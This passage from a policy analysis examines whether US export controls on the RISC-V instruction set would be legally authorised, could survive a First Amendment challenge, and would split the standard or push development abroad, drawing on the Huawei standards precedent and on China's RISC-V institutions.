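A control on the activities of US persons does not depend on an export, so it would avoid the problem with published information. The House Select Committee on China relied on the Export Control Reform Act for its licence proposal, but the Act supports the proposal less than the lawmakers suggested.

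U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* reproduces the relevant section, 50 U.S.C. 4812. It gives the president power over exports of items generally, but over the activities of Americans only where they relate to specific things on a list:

- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical or biological weapons;
- whole plants for making chemical-weapons precursors;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects;
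- foreign military, security or intelligence services.

Commercial work on an instruction set is not on the list. Commerce can require a licence when an American sends controlled technology to China, as the lawmakers say, but that does not mean it can require one for every conversation about RISC-V.

They could still make a case. In December 2022 Congress widened the last item, which had covered only military intelligence services. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, takes part in China's RISC-V committee, and Commerce could probably restrict Americans from helping it. BIS has also read its powers generously before, justifying its 2022 control on chipmaking support on the grounds that the work could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The next section of the Act, 4813, also authorises other actions necessary to carry out the law. But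 BIS would find it harder to connect weapons with an instruction set that companies also use in disk drives, and the general power in section 4813 is a weak basis for ignoring a specific list.

Lawyers have been more cautious than the lawmakers. Wolf told Reuters in 2023 that regulating open discussion was not impossible, which is consistent with his 2019 description of the rules as they then stood. Ron Oleynik of the law firm Holland & Knight told The China Project that restricting RISC-V "goes against the entire U.S. export control regime", since the controls generally do not apply to open, royalty-free technology. His objection is mainly about policy, and BIS could overrule it. CSET calls regulation of RISC-V "legally tenuous".

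The law therefore best supports a narrow control on American help to Chinese military or intelligence bodies. Requiring a licence for all engagement with China would take a much bolder reading of the Act, or a new law.

### What the Swiss seat changes

American work on RISC-V remained under US law after the association moved to Switzerland. Technology of US origin is subject to the EAR wherever it is, unless an exclusion applies, so sending it from Zurich to Shenzhen can need a licence, just as sending it from California can. US-person controls also apply to Americans abroad, so an American engineer at a working-group meeting in Switzerland has the same obligations as one who joins from Texas.

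The RISC-V specification is outside the EAR because it is on a public website. That would be true even if RISC-V International were still based in the United States rather than Switzerland.

The move protects the association as an organisation. A US non-profit is a US person, so BIS could apply a US-person control to everything it did, including running working groups with Chinese members. BIS could not apply that control to a Swiss association whose staff are not American. CSET says the move "severely limits" the government's options. That is true of measures against the association, but the move has much less effect on measures against the American companies and engineers who do a good part of the work.

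ITIF cites fear of breaching sanctions as a reason for the move, but that concern is also less pressing now. In 2020, BIS had only just begun to make exceptions for standards work. Under the rules in place since 2024, most of what members discuss would be outside the EAR even if the association had stayed in the US. Being based in Switzerland is now useful mainly as insurance against future rule changes.

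### The First Amendment

Any control on discussing or publishing RISC-V could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Huang compares an established standard to a published book and argues that Americans have a right to share ideas even when rivals learn from them.

Courts came closest to this question in disputes over encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician challenged a rule requiring a licence to post encryption source code online. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999 that the code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it, so the decision is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code,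 but that judges assessing a regulation should also consider what the code can do.

RISC-V International's specification should be easier to defend than encryption code, because people read it and no computer can run it. A rule against publishing it would probably fail in court. A rule against paid engineering services for named Chinese companies would be more likely to survive, because the government could present it as a limit on business dealings. It is harder to predict whether a court would uphold a licence requirement for commenting on working group drafts, since the comments are speech about a public standard but some recipients work for Huawei.

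## Would controls split the standard or push development abroad?

Even a control that survived in court could backfire. Opponents usually give several reasons at once, saying that RISC-V would split into incompatible versions, that work on it would continue without the Americans, that start-ups would leave the United States, and that large American firms would go back to Arm or x86. These predictions rest on different mechanisms, and not all of them are compatible. For instance, if every American firm went back to Arm, nobody would need a separate American version of RISC-V.

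### A separate American version

Nigel Cory of ITIF gives the fullest account of how the standard might split. He thinks if Washington shut American firms out of RISC-V, they would probably have to use a US-only version while everyone else used the global one. They would also have to pay to design chips for two standards. Software firms would have to decide which version to support with their compilers, which translate code into a processor's instructions. Cory expects them to put the global version first because its market would be larger.

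He does not explain what would force American firms onto a separate version. The lawmakers wanted to require licenses for engagement with China, and reading a public specification hardly counts as engagement. American firms could wait for RISC-V International to publish each new set of instructions and then build processors that follow it. They would start later than their rivals and have no say in the instructions, but their chips would run the same software as everyone else's.

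The standard is more likely to split if someone sets up a rival to RISC-V International, and the lawmakers proposed something close to that. WTTL's *China hawks call for controls on open source chip design* quotes their call for a "robust ecosystem for open-source collaboration among the U.S. and our allies" from which China could not benefit. To exclude China, the U.S. and its allies would have to keep their new instructions secret. The rest of the world would then probably create different instructions to solve the same problems, resulting in two standards.

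The plan would also need support from allies. According to CSIS, the European DARE project has 38 participants and €240 million to develop RISC-V chiplets, small chips that manufacturers combine into larger ones. Europe is funding this work partly to rely less on American suppliers, so it might not want a version of RISC-V that the US government controls.

RISC-V processors can differ without splitting the standard. The base standard has only 47 instructions, and companies may add their own. If one company adds an instruction that speeds up AI calculations, programs that use only the standard instructions still run on its chips and its rivals' chips, while programs that need the new instruction run only on chips that have it. CSIS quotes a spokesperson for the chip designer Ventana, who said the goal was to take every new instruction through the association "to prevent fragmentation in the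 industry". A company in a hurry could still try out an idea on top of the common base.

A political split would be worse, because two bodies would each issue an official standard. They might assign the same 32-bit pattern to different instructions, so a program written for Chinese chips would fail or give wrong answers on American ones.

### Development without the Americans

CSET and CSIS both expect RISC-V development to continue if American firms have to leave. CSET reasons that RISC-V is too important to China's plans for self-reliance in chips for the work to stop. The remaining members would write the new instructions and the Americans would lose their influence, as Redmond also predicted. CSIS cites CSET's article, so the two forecasts are not independent.

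This warning has the best evidence behind it, because something similar happened after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. BIS described the episode in the Federal Register when it changed its rules in 2024. Within a week of the listing, BIS had issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep developing 5G standards with Huawei in recognised standards bodies. A June 2020 rule replaced that licence, but companies told BIS that the new rule's definitions still discouraged them from taking part in standards work.

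The 2020 rule did not cover other companies on the Entity List, which also attended standards meetings, and participants often do not know who the others work for. American companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

BIS widened the exception in 2022, asked for comments and received nine relevant ones. Six said the rules were still holding American companies back. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another warned that listed companies, if shut out, might develop competing standards and not disclose security flaws. BIS concluded that the danger of giving up American leadership "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology. It also agreed that fragmentation could let foreign companies write their own standards, which American firms would have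 to follow or lose customers.

BIS received only nine comments, and most of the commenters wanted looser rules. It also consulted industry and other agencies, but it did not say how many firms had withdrawn or name a standard that had suffered. Its conclusion is still fairly credible, because an agency has little reason to admit that its own controls have backfired. But the harm it admitted was lost influence. It mostly treated fragmentation as a possibility, and 5G remained a single global standard throughout.

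The comparison with RISC-V is also imperfect, because RISC-V is easier to split or abandon than 5G. A phone has to work on networks around the world, so a telecoms company that misses the standards meetings must still follow the resulting standard, whereas a chip company can choose Arm instead. Two computers can also exchange data without sharing an instruction set, so a split in RISC-V would burden software developers but would not stop computers from communicating.

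A control on RISC-V could also keep more Americans away from standards work than the Huawei listing did. BIS had aimed the listing at trade with Huawei, so it could repair the damage to standards work by making exceptions. The lawmakers' proposal is aimed at the cooperation itself, so an exception for standards work would remove much of its purpose.

### Start-ups and large companies

CSET predicts that start-ups may move overseas, or incorporate there from the start, if the government bars them from RISC-V standards work. Moving would help them if the rule applied only to companies registered in the United States. But Gallagher wanted it to cover any American person or company, so it would also apply to Americans working abroad. A start-up in Zurich would still need a licence for its American engineers to work with Chinese ones, and might find it simpler to hire Europeans. The United States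 could then lose jobs even if few existing companies moved.

There is little evidence that controls would push development abroad. ITIF says that many American standards bodies have moved overseas because of worries about sanctions, but a standards body is easier to move than a chip developer because it has no laboratories and few staff. The threat of controls does not seem to have deterred companies from developing RISC-V chips in the United States so far, though an actual rule might. CSIS notes that Intel engineers founded AheadComputing, a RISC-V start-up, in 2024, and that a Korean newspaper reported the same year that Samsung had set up a laboratory in Silicon Valley to design RISC-V chips for AI.

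Jack Kang, a vice president at SiFive, told Reuters that restrictions would cause the United States to lose companies and jobs. In the Reuters report, which The Standard carried, he said restrictions would be "like banning us from working on the internet", but he did not explain how the losses would happen.

Huang argued that even narrow restrictions could stop any American firm that might sell to China from using RISC-V, and that these firms would then have to pay royalties to Arm, which is not American. Broad restrictions could also hurt teaching, because universities might drop RISC-V for fear of instructing someone from an embargoed organisation. CSET likewise thinks large firms may return to a proprietary architecture if they cannot influence RISC-V, and that this would make them less competitive with Chinese designers.

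Either outcome is most plausible for companies that want to build advanced processors and need new instructions to do it. It is less plausible for a company like Nvidia, which could keep using instructions that RISC-V International has already frozen. Nvidia began replacing its own microcontrollers with RISC-V cores in 2015 and in 2024 expected to ship a billion of them.

Some lawmakers might not see a return to Arm or x86 as a loss. Senator Warner's office (2025) called it ironic that American firms were supporting open standards to avoid paying licence fees to other American companies or depending on them. Someone who sees licences as leverage over China would prefer firms to keep buying them.

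Many of the people giving these warnings have money at stake. SiFive sells RISC-V processor designs, and Huang says his products use RISC-V. They know better than a think tank how firms like theirs would react, but they also have a reason to stress the worst outcome.

The large open-source organisations have said less. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Lawmakers Want to Block China from 'American' RISC-V* reported in October 2023 that the Linux Foundation had not answered its request for comment. No later statement by the foundation on RISC-V controls has been found.

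### Controls as a way to delay China

Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about open-source licensing, explains in *Understanding “RISC-y Business”* how a lawmaker could accept most of these warnings and still want controls. He does not endorse the proposals and finds the thinking behind them disturbing.

Mitchell distinguishes the cutting edge, which companies mostly develop in private, from a "common denominator" of technology that anyone can use. He assumes that when the common technology is close behind the cutting edge, the cutting edge advances faster but the leaders are less secure. A country therefore does well to share in calm times. When it fears a war with a rival of similar strength, it may accept slower progress for everyone in return for a safer lead. Mitchell guesses that Washington feels more dominant in technology than in military power and would gladly accept that tradeoff.

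He also suggests that lawmakers targeted RISC-V because they could single it out. Ending the favourable treatment of all open source would badly damage the American software industry, which would fight back, but RISC-V was the only open hardware project he had seen people discuss as a matter of national security.

If Mitchell is right, opponents have to show both that controls would slow American chip design and that they would not slow Chinese design much more. CSET accepts that controls would benefit US economic security if they held back Chinese RISC-V designs, but thinks it unclear whether they would do so significantly.

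If controls caused a real delay, it would most likely be through software. If Google, Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Red Hat returned to Arm and x86 because of controls, those companies would write less of the shared software for RISC-V, and Chinese chipmakers would have to write more of it themselves. That outcome, which Huang fears for American firms, would therefore also do the most to hold China back.

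No one knows how long the delay would last. It would also hurt European and Indian chipmakers. China has people who could do the missing work. In 2023, for example, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head announced a programme to encourage 150,000 developers to learn RISC-V and gain credentials in it.

The United States can also slow Chinese chipmakers without restricting the standard. Experts told Che in 2022 that RISC-V would not protect Chinese firms from every sanction, because American companies dominate chip-design software. ITIF points out that however good China's designs are, it cannot match the best processors without access to leading factories, and suggests controlling manufacturing instead. The November 2026 rule takes roughly this approach. According to Morrison Foerster, it gives chip manufacturers fewer ways to clear advanced chips from designers who are not approved or authorised.

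These alternatives weaken the case for restricting the standard now, especially since CSET thinks RISC-V "doesn't present a threat, yet". A supporter of controls could reply that waiting is a mistake, because by the time ordinary processors are fast enough to worry BIS, RISC-V may have all the software it needs, and forcing Americans out would then achieve little.

### Whether RISC-V is holding together

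China has been building its own RISC-V institutions even though the US has not imposed export controls on RISC-V. The committee that the lawmakers noticed in 2023 belongs to the China Electronics Standardization Association. That same year, nine Chinese chip firms formed an alliance to share RISC-V patents and promised to promote a "healthy" environment, which CSIS suspects means one centred on China. In March 2025, the Chinese government was reportedly planning to issue guidance encouraging the use of RISC-V chips.

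Official support became more explicit in November 2025, at a conference in Zhuhai that the committee helped host. SESEC's *RISC-V Conference Highlights China’s Push for Global Open-Source Chip Leadership* reports that Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of industry, called RISC-V a key path to self-reliance in AI chips and high-performance processors. He promised more policy support and an independent open-source ecosystem. Chinese institutes released a "standards system" for the RISC-V industry at the conference, and the association that runs the committee signed a cooperation agreement with Brazil's semiconductor association.

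So RISC-V could split even without export controls. But a national committee can promote a shared standard instead of replacing it, and SESEC mentions no Chinese instructions that conflict with the global ones. It also thinks the new system gives foreign companies clearer ways to take part.

Chinese institutions still bring their proposals to RISC-V International. On 31 August 2026 its board approved a specification for memory protection, which limits the parts of memory a program can reach. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University led the work. This is good evidence of unity, because a group preparing to break away would have less reason to put its work through the common process.

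American firms are also still cooperating. The chief technology officer of MIPS, an American processor designer owned by the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, says the company is working closely with Chinese companies on RISC-V standards. DigiTimes' *News tagged MIPS* (2026) describes US-Chinese cooperation on RISC-V as still deepening. The association's directory lists 89 organisations from China and 87 from the United States, although membership alone is weak evidence that their chips will stay compatible.

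New common specifications bear on whether the standard would split. In 2024 RISC-V International ratified RVA23, a standard set of extensions that software developers can expect to find on a processor. In 2026 it followed with version 1.0 of a server specification, which gives machines from different manufacturers the same basic interface between hardware and software.

Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning told a conference in July 2026 that companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe were working "as one unified ecosystem" (Shen, 2026, *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*). Alibaba develops RISC-V processors, and in 2016 it bought the South China Morning Post, which held the conference. Qi's remarks are therefore weaker evidence of cooperation than the specifications that Chinese and American engineers have continued to write together.

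They have done so without controls. If the US government now forced the Americans out, Chinese institutions would be better prepared to take over the work than they were in 2023, because they now have an established committee, shared patents and a ministry's promise of support.
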